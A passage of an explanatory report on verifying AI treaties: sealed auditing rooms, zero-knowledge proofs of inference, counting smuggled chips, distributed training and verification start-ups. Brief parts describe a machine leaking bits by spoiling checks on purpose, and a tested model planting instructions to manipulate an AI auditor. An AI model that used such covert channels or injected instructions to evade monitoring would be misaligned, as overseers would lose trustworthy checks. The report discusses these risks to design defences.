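The groups then compare verdicts, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. The inspectors' computer could still send a hidden message through the timing or colour of its light, so the verdict passes through a relay that the company owns. The relay turns the light into an electrical signal and back again, then sends it on at a fixed or random time. The company could use the relay to change the verdict, so another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the inspectors' computer for comparison.

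One leak is still possible despite these measures. The inspectors' computer can deliberately give a wrong answer, which makes the groups disagree and prevents a verdict. The inspectors outside see that the check has failed, and so learn one bit about whatever the computer has read. Cankaya suggests agreeing on a tolerable number of faults and treating anything above it as suspicious.

A low limit may not be enough. Suppose there are 300 checks a day and the agreement tolerates three faults. The computer can choose which three checks to spoil, and the number of possible choices is

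(300 × 299 × 298) / 6 ≈ 4.5 million,

which is enough to carry log₂(4,500,000) ≈ 22 bits a day. Smuggling out a terabyte of weights at that rate would take about a billion years, but a 256-bit encryption key would be out in 12 days. The company should therefore keep keys and passwords out of the room. The third group of computers helps as well, because it shows which of the other two keeps disagreeing.

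Honest verdicts also reveal some information. If the inspectors could ask whether a model's score was below any limit they chose, seven yes-or-no answers would reveal the score to within one percentage point. The two governments would therefore need to agree in advance on which questions are allowed.

Parts of this design have precedents. CIVET, a nuclear information barrier, analyses radiation data on simple hardware and releases only a go or no-go result. The TrustGuard project prototyped a small "sentry" that rechecks a processor's work before letting the output leave. The sentry's hardware description is only 3,543 lines long, but everyone has to trust that one sentry. Cankaya's version, in which no computer relies on another being trustworthy, is a working draft and leaves open how to install and power the machines securely.

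### Proving a result without showing the data

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the company's weights would never leave its own computers. Such a proof convinces a checker that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Cankaya gives the form of the statement as

"I know a w such that C(x, w) = y."

C is the model's computation, x is a user's request, y is the reply, and w is the hidden part, including the weights. The company publishes a commitment to its weights beforehand, and the proof shows that the weights in w match it. Proving a test score instead would require C to cover every task in the test as well as the marking. The proof would then show, for example, that the model behind this commitment solved 30 of the test's 200 tasks.

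The proof works because polynomials are easy to compare. The company's program records every step of the computation as numbers, turns them into polynomials, and commits to them with a hash. A wrong step gives a different polynomial from the right one. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the checker tests them at random points.

In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), one of the newest systems, the basic arithmetic uses 2,130,706,433 possible numbers. A false polynomial of degree 1,000 would survive a test at one random number with a probability of at most

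1,000 / 2,130,706,433, or about one in two million.

Solberg draws the random points from a far larger set and puts the chance of accepting a false proof at roughly one in 10³¹.

### How long a proof takes

The difficulty has been how long proofs take to make. According to Cankaya, zkLLM, one of the first systems built for language models, took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 to make a proof for 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter model.

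On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with academic and industry collaborators to prove which AI model produced an answer. They ran it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, which is roughly 5,000 times faster, though the earlier proof may have used different hardware.

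Other developers have made different compromises. Solberg's Sable proves whole replies, including how the model picked each token, but does not hide the weights completely. Song's FlashProve-Next checks random samples of the work done by a company's ordinary software. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers training.

| System | Parameters in the model | Work covered | Time to make the proof | Hides the weights |
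|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | About 220 s | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | Random samples from one response | 450 s | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | One 512-token check of training | 131 s | Yes |

Making a proof still takes far more computing than running the model. Pogorelec reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) that FlashProve needs about 72 times as much per chip, or 94 times under the heaviest load. Solberg measured 41 to 50 times for Sable. No company could prove every reply with that much extra computing, but inspectors need only a sample. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 300 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 47 minutes. A single chip could even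 produce the 8,200 proofs a day that inspectors would need to find a one-in-a-million violation. Checking each proof takes about 17 seconds on ordinary processors.

This is a big change for a method that Cankaya's draft treats as a fallback, to use if it matures. But those 47 minutes cover less checking than they seem to. Solberg notes that a FlashProve proof by default checks only the single token that follows each 1,024-token stretch. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. The published tests also stop at 1,024 tokens, while the conversations in Cankaya's example run to 6,000.

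Checking samples can be much faster if both sides accept weaker evidence. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model. It also tests a method in which the company commits to a record of the computation and opens only a few entries. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds. However, the company has to reveal the weights behind those entries, so repeated checks would disclose more and more of the model.

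Proofs are still too slow to cover a whole training run, so they can only check samples of it. The example model in the section on capability rules was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 29 billion pieces of 512 tokens. Even at zkLLMPoT's speed for a much smaller model, proving these pieces one after another would take about 120,000 years.

### What the proofs leave out

Proof systems work with whole numbers, but AI chips use rounded decimals, so FlashProve and Sable prove an integer version of the model, which does not always give the same answer as the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's version had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, Sable's versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests.

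An honest company that served the ordinary model could therefore fail to produce a matching proof, as Song points out. A treaty could require data centres to serve the integer version, but developers would object to any loss of quality. Song's system avoids this problem by allowing for rounding in each small step. With its default settings, though, it would accept a response in which just under half of the computing was wrong. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work.

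The software may have flaws too. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is secure. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. Each Sable proof discloses a little about the model. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, and recommends Sable for open-weight models.

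A proof shows that the company has a valid record of the computation, but not which chip did the work or what else the data centre was doing. Inspectors would still need the network taps, and the company would have to prove that the reply in the proof is the one whose hash the tap recorded.

### Choosing a method for capability tests

The three methods compare quite differently when the job is a secret test of a secret model.

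| | TEE and attestation | Auditing environment | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the two sides must trust | The chip's maker and whoever guards the machine | Their own computers, simple optical parts and the guards | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Computing needed | Only the original run | Three or more repeats of each sampled job | About 40 to 95 times the original for each sampled job |
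| Time to a result | Immediate | About as long as repeating the job | Minutes for a batch of short requests |
| Are the test questions hidden from the developer? | Yes, if the chip is sound | Yes, if only the verdict leaves the room | No |

The last row is the main problem for zero-knowledge proofs. The company has to run the model on the questions to make the proof, so it sees them. Length is another obstacle. UK AISI allows up to 2.5 million tokens for one attempt at a hacking task. FlashProve would take more than six hours to prove that many, even if it could handle text that long. Sable's longest published proof covers 16,384 tokens. The proof would also have to cover the tools and the simulated network that the model attacks.

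Proofs are better suited to linking a test result to the model in use. The inspectors could test the model in a sealed room in February, then ask for proofs in March that the same weights produced a random sample of replies. The report of the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) says current methods make it feasible to prove which version of a model is running, and gives this link to earlier tests as a reason to do it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development. TEEs could add further protection, as long as the result doesn't depend on them alone.

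That leaves the auditing environment for the test itself. Its splitters send every input to every group of computers, so the company's machines receive the secret questions and the inspectors' machines receive the weights. Neither side can let the other take its machines home afterwards, so the machines would have to stay under joint guard or be shredded.

A room in every data centre would keep the weights on site but give each government many places to guard. Scher and Thiergart consider a single data centre that both sides trust. The company would have to move its weights there, and inspectors would need to be sure that it had brought the right model. A hash of the weights would confirm this if inspectors could compare it with what the company runs in its own building.

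Elicitation is the test least suited to the room, because every answer the engineers read is information leaving it. An AI agent inside the room could do this work instead and release only the final result. In Agentic Witnessing, a system Cankaya describes, an AI auditor already reads private files and can give only four answers: true, false, unsure or error. But the agent would have to read text written by the model it was testing, and the system's designers warn that such text could contain instructions meant to manipulate the agent.

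## What about undeclared computers and models already released?

*Undeclared compute* refers to AI chips that the prover has not reported and the verifier cannot monitor. A network tap records only the traffic on its own cable, and an auditing environment can recheck only declared work. A company could therefore pass every check in Guizhou while training a forbidden model in a building the American inspectors don't know about.

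Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the easiest route, so a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in declared buildings but only 20% in hidden ones, a cheating government will build a hidden one, and the inspectors' chance of catching it will be 20% no matter how good their taps are.

### Counting chips

Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so a verifier could start there and keep a running total for each country:

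undeclared chips = chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips scrapped − chips declared.

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, perhaps using cameras and hard-to-fake serial numbers. They prefer tracking chips to tracking electricity or algorithms, because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up almost no space. Chips already in use are harder to track, because someone has to establish where they are and who owns them after the fact.

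Outsiders have tried to do this sum for China. They measure the result in *H100-equivalents*, which convert each chip's speed into a number of Nvidia H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources:

| Source of the chips | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
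| Made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Suppose China declared 1.36 million H100-equivalents within its borders, the central estimate for legal purchases and domestic chips combined. On these figures, American inspectors would expect about 450,000 more from smuggling, but the true number could be less than half that or three times as much. Even without smuggling, China could hide about 200,000 because the estimate of domestic production is so uncertain.

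ChinaTalk also published a second estimate, which works backwards from the computing that Chinese models need and came to almost the same total. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second method assumes that about 20% of the country's chips are working at any moment, and anything from 10% to 30% is plausible. The total would be about 5.6 million at 10% and about 1.9 million at 30%.

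A declaration from Beijing would not establish how much computing power China has unless the two sides had agreed on units. A reader's comment under the first ChinaTalk article cites a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the speaker meant 16-bit arithmetic, or 800,000 if the speaker meant 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip performs twice as fast. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China, which count only verified systems, as lower bounds.

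The American total is larger and in some ways easier to count. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the world total is 20 million H100-equivalents, a figure ChinaTalk takes from Epoch AI, those shares are roughly 14 million and 2 million. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's total, and Google alone holds about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. These companies publish accounts that a Chinese analyst can read, but an error of only 1% in the American count would still amount to 140,000 H100-equivalents.

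Any such count also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that newly sold capacity doubles every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, the American chip firm Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, about as much as the estimate above for all AI computing power in China.

China still makes few enough AI chips that counting them is worthwhile. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, so inspectors could count memory as well as finished chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories increase their output, so this check will get weaker.

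### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the largest gap in the records for chips inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached the country illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. The first starts with court cases and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI discounts this count for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scales it up for undiscovered cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gives a median of about 700,000.

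The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI estimates it at 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but gives a range of 10% to 80%, which the evidence does little to narrow.

The 660,000 smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's computing power, which is the relevant comparison for an inspector there. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is fair from the company's position, since the chips are about 3% of the world's stock.

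Comparing two countries' customs records can reveal possible smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Some of the gap may come from goods that the two customs services classified differently. Seizures account for very little of it. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million of AI servers falsely declared as electrical components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). The gap is about 260 times the value of that shipment.

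Chinese records also help. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combined Chinese government documents with trade and company data and found that universities were one route by which restricted chips reach China. A government would presumably publish fewer procurement notices if it knew inspectors were reading them.

Physical inspections can also leave it unclear where chips are, as a recent case shows. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified substantially all the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that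 Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia had made the chips, knew how many it had sold and was auditing a customer that wanted to keep buying. An inspector from a rival government would have much less information and leverage.

An agreement could make the count easier by offering an amnesty. Chinese owners have little reason to declare chips that they bought in breach of American law, especially if the US government might use the list to cut off their suppliers. If both governments agreed not to punish past purchases, owners might declare some of the 660,000. Export controls make counting harder because banned chips are shipped without accurate paperwork, though licensing can create records. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand,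 Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, many of them in Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia. Those machines are outside both the US and China, so a bilateral agreement would cover them only if the host governments joined or the firms had to declare what they rent.

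### Satellites and electricity

A large data centre is hard to hide from above once an analyst knows where to look, because it has long flat roofs, rows of backup generators, a substation and big cooling fans. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses overhead images to track a site in Inner Mongolia. Analysts looked for coloured streaks over the fans, which appear when the blades are turning, to judge whether buildings were running. In one case they used cars parked outside. They estimated the site's power use from its cooling equipment and converted that into a number of chips, which gave 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100-equivalents by August 2026.

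The method gives a rough estimate. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, used cooling equipment to estimate the power capacity of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis at between 200 and 500 megawatts. The published figure was 300. If the Horinger estimate is off by the same proportion, the true number of chips there could be anywhere between 54,000 and 135,000. Satellite images also don't show whether the racks are full, so Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of them are, based on a reported figure for the surrounding district.

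Satellite images are most useful for checking existing claims. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates announced that its steel structure was complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that workers had not finished the foundations. FAS considers ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centres without prior leads, and limits its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. At Horinger's ratio of power to chips, a 50-megawatt site would hold about 24,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of their nominal speed, those chips could do 10²⁴ operations, the strictest proposed limit on a training run, in about 29 hours.

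Electricity records can expose a false claim even when nobody has seen the building. Grunewald writes that a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion of AI servers, which would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Thailand's total data-centre capacity is only a few hundred megawatts, so it is reasonable to ask whether the servers stayed there. The same comparison would be less useful in China or the United States, where 100 megawatts is hard to distinguish within the load of an industrial region and the government under inspection could alter the grid's records.

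### Six approaches that may fail together

Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" approaches to verification. Each is supposed to be able to verify compliance, including at hidden data centres, without the others.

| Approach | Depends on | How it would deal with a hidden data centre | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips | The chips stop working unless they receive permission | Today's features are probably breakable, and old chips lack them |
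| Network taps | Attached devices | Inspectors track chips from the factory, or lock the servers | The strongest taps require redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Attached devices | The same two methods | Readings are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | People | An employee reports it | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | People | An employee gives it away | Some people lie well |
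| Intelligence agencies | People, intercepted signals and hacking | Agents find it without the prover's consent | Others cannot easily check the evidence |

The claim that these checks fail independently is fairly convincing for a declared data centre. A flaw in a network tap does not make an engineer less likely to report a violation, and an intelligence agency that has recruited the engineer can learn of the violation even if the power meter fails.

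The hardware approaches are much less convincing for hidden computers. A tap or meter is useless in a building that inspectors have never entered, so both approaches that use attached devices fall back on tracking chips from the factory or locking the servers that hold them. Locks on the chips themselves would also have to be in place before the chips were hidden. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone would first have to find the factories and perhaps the older clusters, probably with human sources and satellite images, and that this makes the approach only partly redundant. A large batch of chips that left the factory before the agreement could therefore defeat all three hardware approaches.

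The three approaches that depend on people also share a weakness. If a government staffs a secret project with a small, well-chosen group, there are fewer possible whistleblowers, nervous interviewees and recruits for a foreign agency.

The difference is large. If six approaches each had a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, and their failures were truly independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

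1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%.

If they really amounted to two approaches, one based on chips and one on people, it would be

1 − 0.7² = 51%.

The truth is presumably somewhere between, since intelligence agencies can also intercept signals and break into computers.

The number of people who know about a secret site matters just as much. Suppose each of them has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is then 92% if 500 people know, but under 10% if only 20 do. This assumes that they decide independently, but fear of prison would probably influence them all in the same direction.

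Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to improve those odds. Employees could confidentially read what their employer has told the inspectors, so someone who works in a fifth building would notice if the declaration listed only four. Regular in-person meetings with inspectors would make it harder for a government to silence employees, and programmes could offer anonymity and money. These measures could start with relatively little preparation, which is an advantage over hardware that nobody has built. But inspectors can meet regularly only with people they know about, which would exclude the staff of a secret site. The best informant may instead be a former colleague who noticed that forty good engineers had left at the same time.

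### Training spread over small sites

Scher and Thiergart conclude more firmly that governments should rely mainly on tracking chips, because searching for hidden data centres may not work. They would use cheap methods first. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none left. Later, chips could prove their approximate location by answering signals from servers around the world. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that reaches the server four milliseconds after it sends a signal must come from within 600 kilometres of it. A cheat can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and answers from elsewhere.

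One of their reasons is that a training run no longer has to fit in one building. In ordinary training, many groups of chips each work on different data and combine their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In a method called DiLoCo, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it alone for several hundred steps. The sites then average their changes and start again from the result.

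Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, trained small models on eight groups of machines working this way and matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025) reported a roughly hundredfold cut in the bandwidth needed for models with billions of parameters, partly by sending a piece of the model at a time. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect had already used a version of the method on borrowed machines across three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. By the formula for training computation, that is 6 × 10²² operations, or 6% of the strictest proposed limit. A government in 2026 could do far more than this public demonstration did.

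The earlier example model has 300 billion parameters, so at two bytes per parameter, one exchange is 600 gigabytes. If each training step takes 30 seconds and the sites exchange results after every step, each site needs a connection of about 160 gigabits a second. If they exchange results every 500 steps, each needs only 0.32 gigabits a second, which an ordinary commercial fibre line can carry. A developer could then split a 10,000-chip run across ten sites of 1,000 chips each. At Horinger's ratio, each site would draw about two megawatts, making it far too small to stand out in a satellite image.

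The two studies differ most here. Baker and colleagues set their threshold at thousands of chips, but suggest that hundreds of thousands might be more practical. They count one owner's scattered chips as a single cluster, so a training run split across sites would still break the rules, but someone would have to find its parts. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of about 5,000 chips could be used together, and that governments may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Their lower threshold seems safer if a state is trying to hide chips, although it means many more inspections.

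Declared sites are easier to keep out of a split run. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a link to the outside that is fast enough to send a model's answers but too slow for training. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip and 18 bits per token, the answers need only 4.6 megabits a second. At that speed, one 600-gigabyte exchange would take 12 days. Compressing each number to four bits would cut that to three days, but the example run could still complete only about 26 exchanges in its 79 days, which is too slow to be practical. The limit would not affect sites that inspectors have not found.

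Splitting a declared run across sites could even make it easier to check. Each site works on its own between exchanges, so an inspector who has the starting weights, the data and the finishing weights can repeat one site's share without repeating the rest. If ten sites shared the example run with its 1,000 checkpoints, the time to repeat one stretch would fall from about eight days to less than one. With the same computing, inspectors could spread their checks over ten times as many places in the run, though they would not cover more of it in total.

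### Models that anyone can download

Hidden chips matter more when powerful models are already available to run on them. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can copy one, change it and run it without telling its developer.

A check before release can therefore show what a model was able to do on that day, but not how people will use it later. The hash that identifies an approved model in Guizhou does not help inspectors find copies elsewhere. A list of forbidden hashes will not match a copy that somebody has altered even slightly. Inspectors could compare the weights themselves to see whether two models were related, but they would first need to know that the second model existed.

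After release, the developer's consent also stops mattering. Z.ai could fully honour a promise to keep GLM-5.3 away from cyberattacks while thousands of strangers in the US, China or elsewhere removed the model's safeguards. Finding a dangerous copy on a server in Virginia would not show that China had broken an agreement.

A capability rule for open-weight models would therefore have to apply before release. This would affect the two countries differently. An American company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can withdraw the service or tighten its safeguards, but a Chinese company that has published the weights can do neither. Beijing would have to accept tests before release or tell its most successful developers to stop publishing weights. The two governments could only record the models already released as a baseline and try to limit what people build from them.

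Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese models. Such traces could point inspectors to undeclared computers if whoever used them released the resulting model.

Further training on a released model is the harder problem, as the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 showed. A secret project that starts from published weights can skip the long initial training run, the part that needs a large building.

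It can also learn from another model's answers, through distillation. DeepSeek (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes how the company used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its large reasoning model, to train smaller ones. A 32-billion-parameter model taught this way scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics competition. The same base model scored 47% after DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. If each example averaged 5,000 tokens and the small model read them all twice, the computation would be

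6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹,

which 45 H100s could do in a day. The length of the examples is a guess, but even ten times as much would be a small job.

The student model has its own hash and perhaps a different structure, and nothing in its file identifies its teacher. In a declared data centre, inspectors could ask for the training data and see where it came from. Elsewhere, they would have to monitor how the teacher is used. A company with a closed model can look for customers who request suspicious numbers of answers. The owner of an open-weight model cannot do this, because the student's developer can run the teacher on its own chips.

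### How much hidden computing matters

How much undeclared compute a government can tolerate depends on the rule. The table shows how many H100s, running at 40% of their nominal speed, could break each limit in 90 days. The last column compares that number with the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates are inside China.

| Rule | H100s needed | Share of chips inside China |
|---|---|---|
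| No training run above 10²⁶ operations | 32,500 | 1.8% |
| No training run above 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 0.18% |
| No training run above 10²⁴ | 325 | 0.018% |
| No further training of an existing model above 10²³ | 33 | 0.002% |
| No use of an unapproved model with one terabyte of weights | About 16, for any length of time | 0.001% |

Sixteen chips fill two standard servers, which together have enough memory to hold the model. To verify the first rule, a Chinese inspector would have to account for all but 0.2% of America's 14 million chips.

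Present estimates are much less precise than that. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, 290,000, is nine times the number of chips in the top row. With good access to factories, customs records and declared sites, inspectors might eventually account for enough chips to enforce the first rule, and perhaps the second. Enforcing the last two would require searching ordinary office buildings, and a government would depend on informants and chance discoveries.

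Undeclared computers undermine a rule that only slows the leaders less than they undermine a ban. If the most advanced declared models took 10²⁷ operations to train, a secret site with 32,500 chips would need about two and a half years to match one of them, so a 90-day waiting period would still work. The margin shrinks as training methods improve and chips get faster. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a fixed level of ability indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments learn which abilities are coming and can prepare defences before those abilities spread.

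## Who is building the software, and how ready is it?

Two small companies are testing equipment with the stated aim of verifying agreements on AI. Lucid Computing, an American start-up, is fitting monitoring devices to two servers in Europe. The British firm Amodo is building a pilot on a single rack. A few nonprofit researchers and open-source programmers work on the same problem, and several companies sell related tools for other purposes. The algorithms are well ahead of the work of building them into a system, installing it, guarding it and trying to break it.

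### Lucid Computing

Lucid was founded in December 2024 and has about fifteen people, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). Its main product is a receipt, called an AI Passport, for each answer a model produces. The receipt identifies the model, gives the results of any policy checks, and includes an attestation from the machine that produced the answer. Lucid also keeps a registry of enrolled chips and checks their location by timing signals to known servers. It rents out its own computers with these features installed.

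Nexithon Technologies reports that Lucid closed a seed round of $13 million on 4 November 2026. The investors include Juniper Ventures, Halcyon Futures, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund and Lionheart Ventures, which has also backed Anthropic. The best-documented part of the round is one of the smallest. Acheter-Louer.fr, a French property-media group, paid $249,992 for 28,550 shares, or 0.24% of the company. That implies a value of

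$249,992 / 0.0024 ≈ $104 million.

However, the 0.24% holds only if the round closes in full, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that it had already closed. Until Lucid publishes its own figure, $13 million is better treated as the reported size of the round than as money Lucid has received.

Lucid says it has its first commercial contracts. Its revenue comes from engineering services and computer rental, so customers are not yet paying it to verify international agreements. It plans to spend part of the new money on a dedicated verification cluster and on first deployments with AI laboratories, data-centre operators and public bodies.

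It also lends researchers space in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, free if they agree to publish their findings. Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program* describes one cabinet with room for instruments, but no guaranteed AI chips and none of the fast connections that training needs. A researcher could learn there how to install a power meter or a network tap without disrupting a live site, but not what either device would record during a large training run.

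### A testbed for attackers

Lucid's more ambitious project is in Europe, inside a government-funded research institute that runs computing clusters for domestic users. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first version with two servers, each holding eight H100 chips, which continue to do their normal work. The system has to support three claims:

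- **Where the chips are.** A security board starts before the rest of the server, checks its firmware and gives it a fixed identity, which auditors match to a physical location.
- **How the operator uses them.** The same board signs readings of the server's power use, while a programmable network card limits and measures its traffic. Another computer compares these readings with a signed list of declared jobs.
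- **Which model they have loaded.** Trusted execution environments in the processors and AI chips sign a statement about the model.

After each comparison, the system issues a receipt that contains a hash of the previous receipt, so nobody can remove one without breaking the chain.

Unlike Cankaya's design, Lucid's commits to measurements of the network traffic and never keeps the traffic itself, so an inspector has no recorded answers to recompute. This helps privacy, but it makes the third claim depend on signatures from Intel's and Nvidia's hardware, which a Chinese inspector might reasonably refuse to trust. Lucid Computing intends to add recomputation later. Until then, it relies on overlapping checks so that one broken part does not defeat the whole system.

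The institute decides how to attack the system, and Lucid doesn't see the plan in advance. The attackers will try to replace firmware, forge attestations, falsify power readings, route data through hidden channels, flood the monitors and tamper with the hardware. Lucid then repairs what they break. The two organisations agree on publication rules before testing starts, and they publish the results even if the system fails.

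Lucid has set four acceptance targets. The first is an error of at most 10% when it estimates computation from power use. On 16 chips, 10% is less than two chips' worth of work. In a data centre with 100,000, it would be 10,000 chips, and at 40% of their nominal speed these could reach the strictest proposed limit on a training run in

10²⁴ / (10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 250,000 seconds,

or about three days. Random errors would mostly cancel out across thousands of servers. But if some kinds of work always draw less power than the benchmarks predict, the error would be the same on every server, and a cheat would look for exactly that kind of work.

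The second target is to detect an unauthorised move of the chips, but it doesn't specify a number of attempts, so meeting it may show little. Even if the attackers moved a server ten times and the system detected every move, it could still miss up to 26% of moves, at 95% confidence. The third target, detecting traffic above an approved level, has the same problem. The fourth is to fix every flaw rated high or critical that the tests uncover, which is easier when the attackers find fewer flaws.

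Lucid allows 18 months for the project, so if it started in mid-2026, it will end around the beginning of 2028. The project would produce a working demonstration, a published design and a record of the attacks. Lucid says these would not amount to "a treaty-grade verification stack".

### Amodo's pilot and status report

Amodo Design has offices in Sheffield and London and does engineering work for start-ups, universities, governments and philanthropists. The company says in a job advertisement, *AI Verification*, that it wants to make sure verification tools get built, whether by Amodo or someone else.

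Its pilot combines network taps with DiFR, the method for checking whether a declared model produced a recorded answer, on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the pilot briefly and gives no results. DiFR alone checks whatever record the company supplies, and the tap adds a check on whether that record matches the data that left the building.

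Amodo's pilot could detect a substituted model without relying on the chip maker's signature, while Lucid's pilot checks where the servers are and how heavily they are being used.

Amodo also works on several components separately, including packet hashing, power analysis and memory wipes. One of its questions is whether a passive splitter on the fastest optical cables leaves enough light for both the data centre and the tap to read the signal. Cankaya writes that the answer will determine whether inspectors can install taps inside data centres quickly and at a realistic cost, or should concentrate on the cables that leave the building.

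Amodo has also used programmable network processors to prototype the slow links that Scher and Thiergart suggested for keeping small groups of chips from training together. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from MIRI's technical governance team, tested this idea on real AI chips and found that such limits separate training from inference. These limits are simpler than hashing everything, but they can't show which model is running.

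Amodo has published a frank assessment of the field, the Verification SitRep, which grades 17 strands of work needed for taps and recomputation. According to *Fides*, an open-source project that builds on it, four are active, six have not started, seven are not on track, and one, memory wipes, is uncertain. Those figures add up to 18, so the summary probably counts one strand twice. None of the grades means "finished". Lucid Computing names some of the weak areas:

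| Part of the system | What it has to do | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the recomputation servers | Protect weights and private messages during a check | Not on track |
| Reporting | Deliver a verdict that both sides can rely on | Not on track |
| Assurance of tap installation | Show that every relevant cable passes through a working tap | Not on track |
| Physical security and audits | Stop either side from altering the equipment | Not on track |
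| Red-teaming of recomputation | Find out whether skilled attackers can fool the check | Not started |

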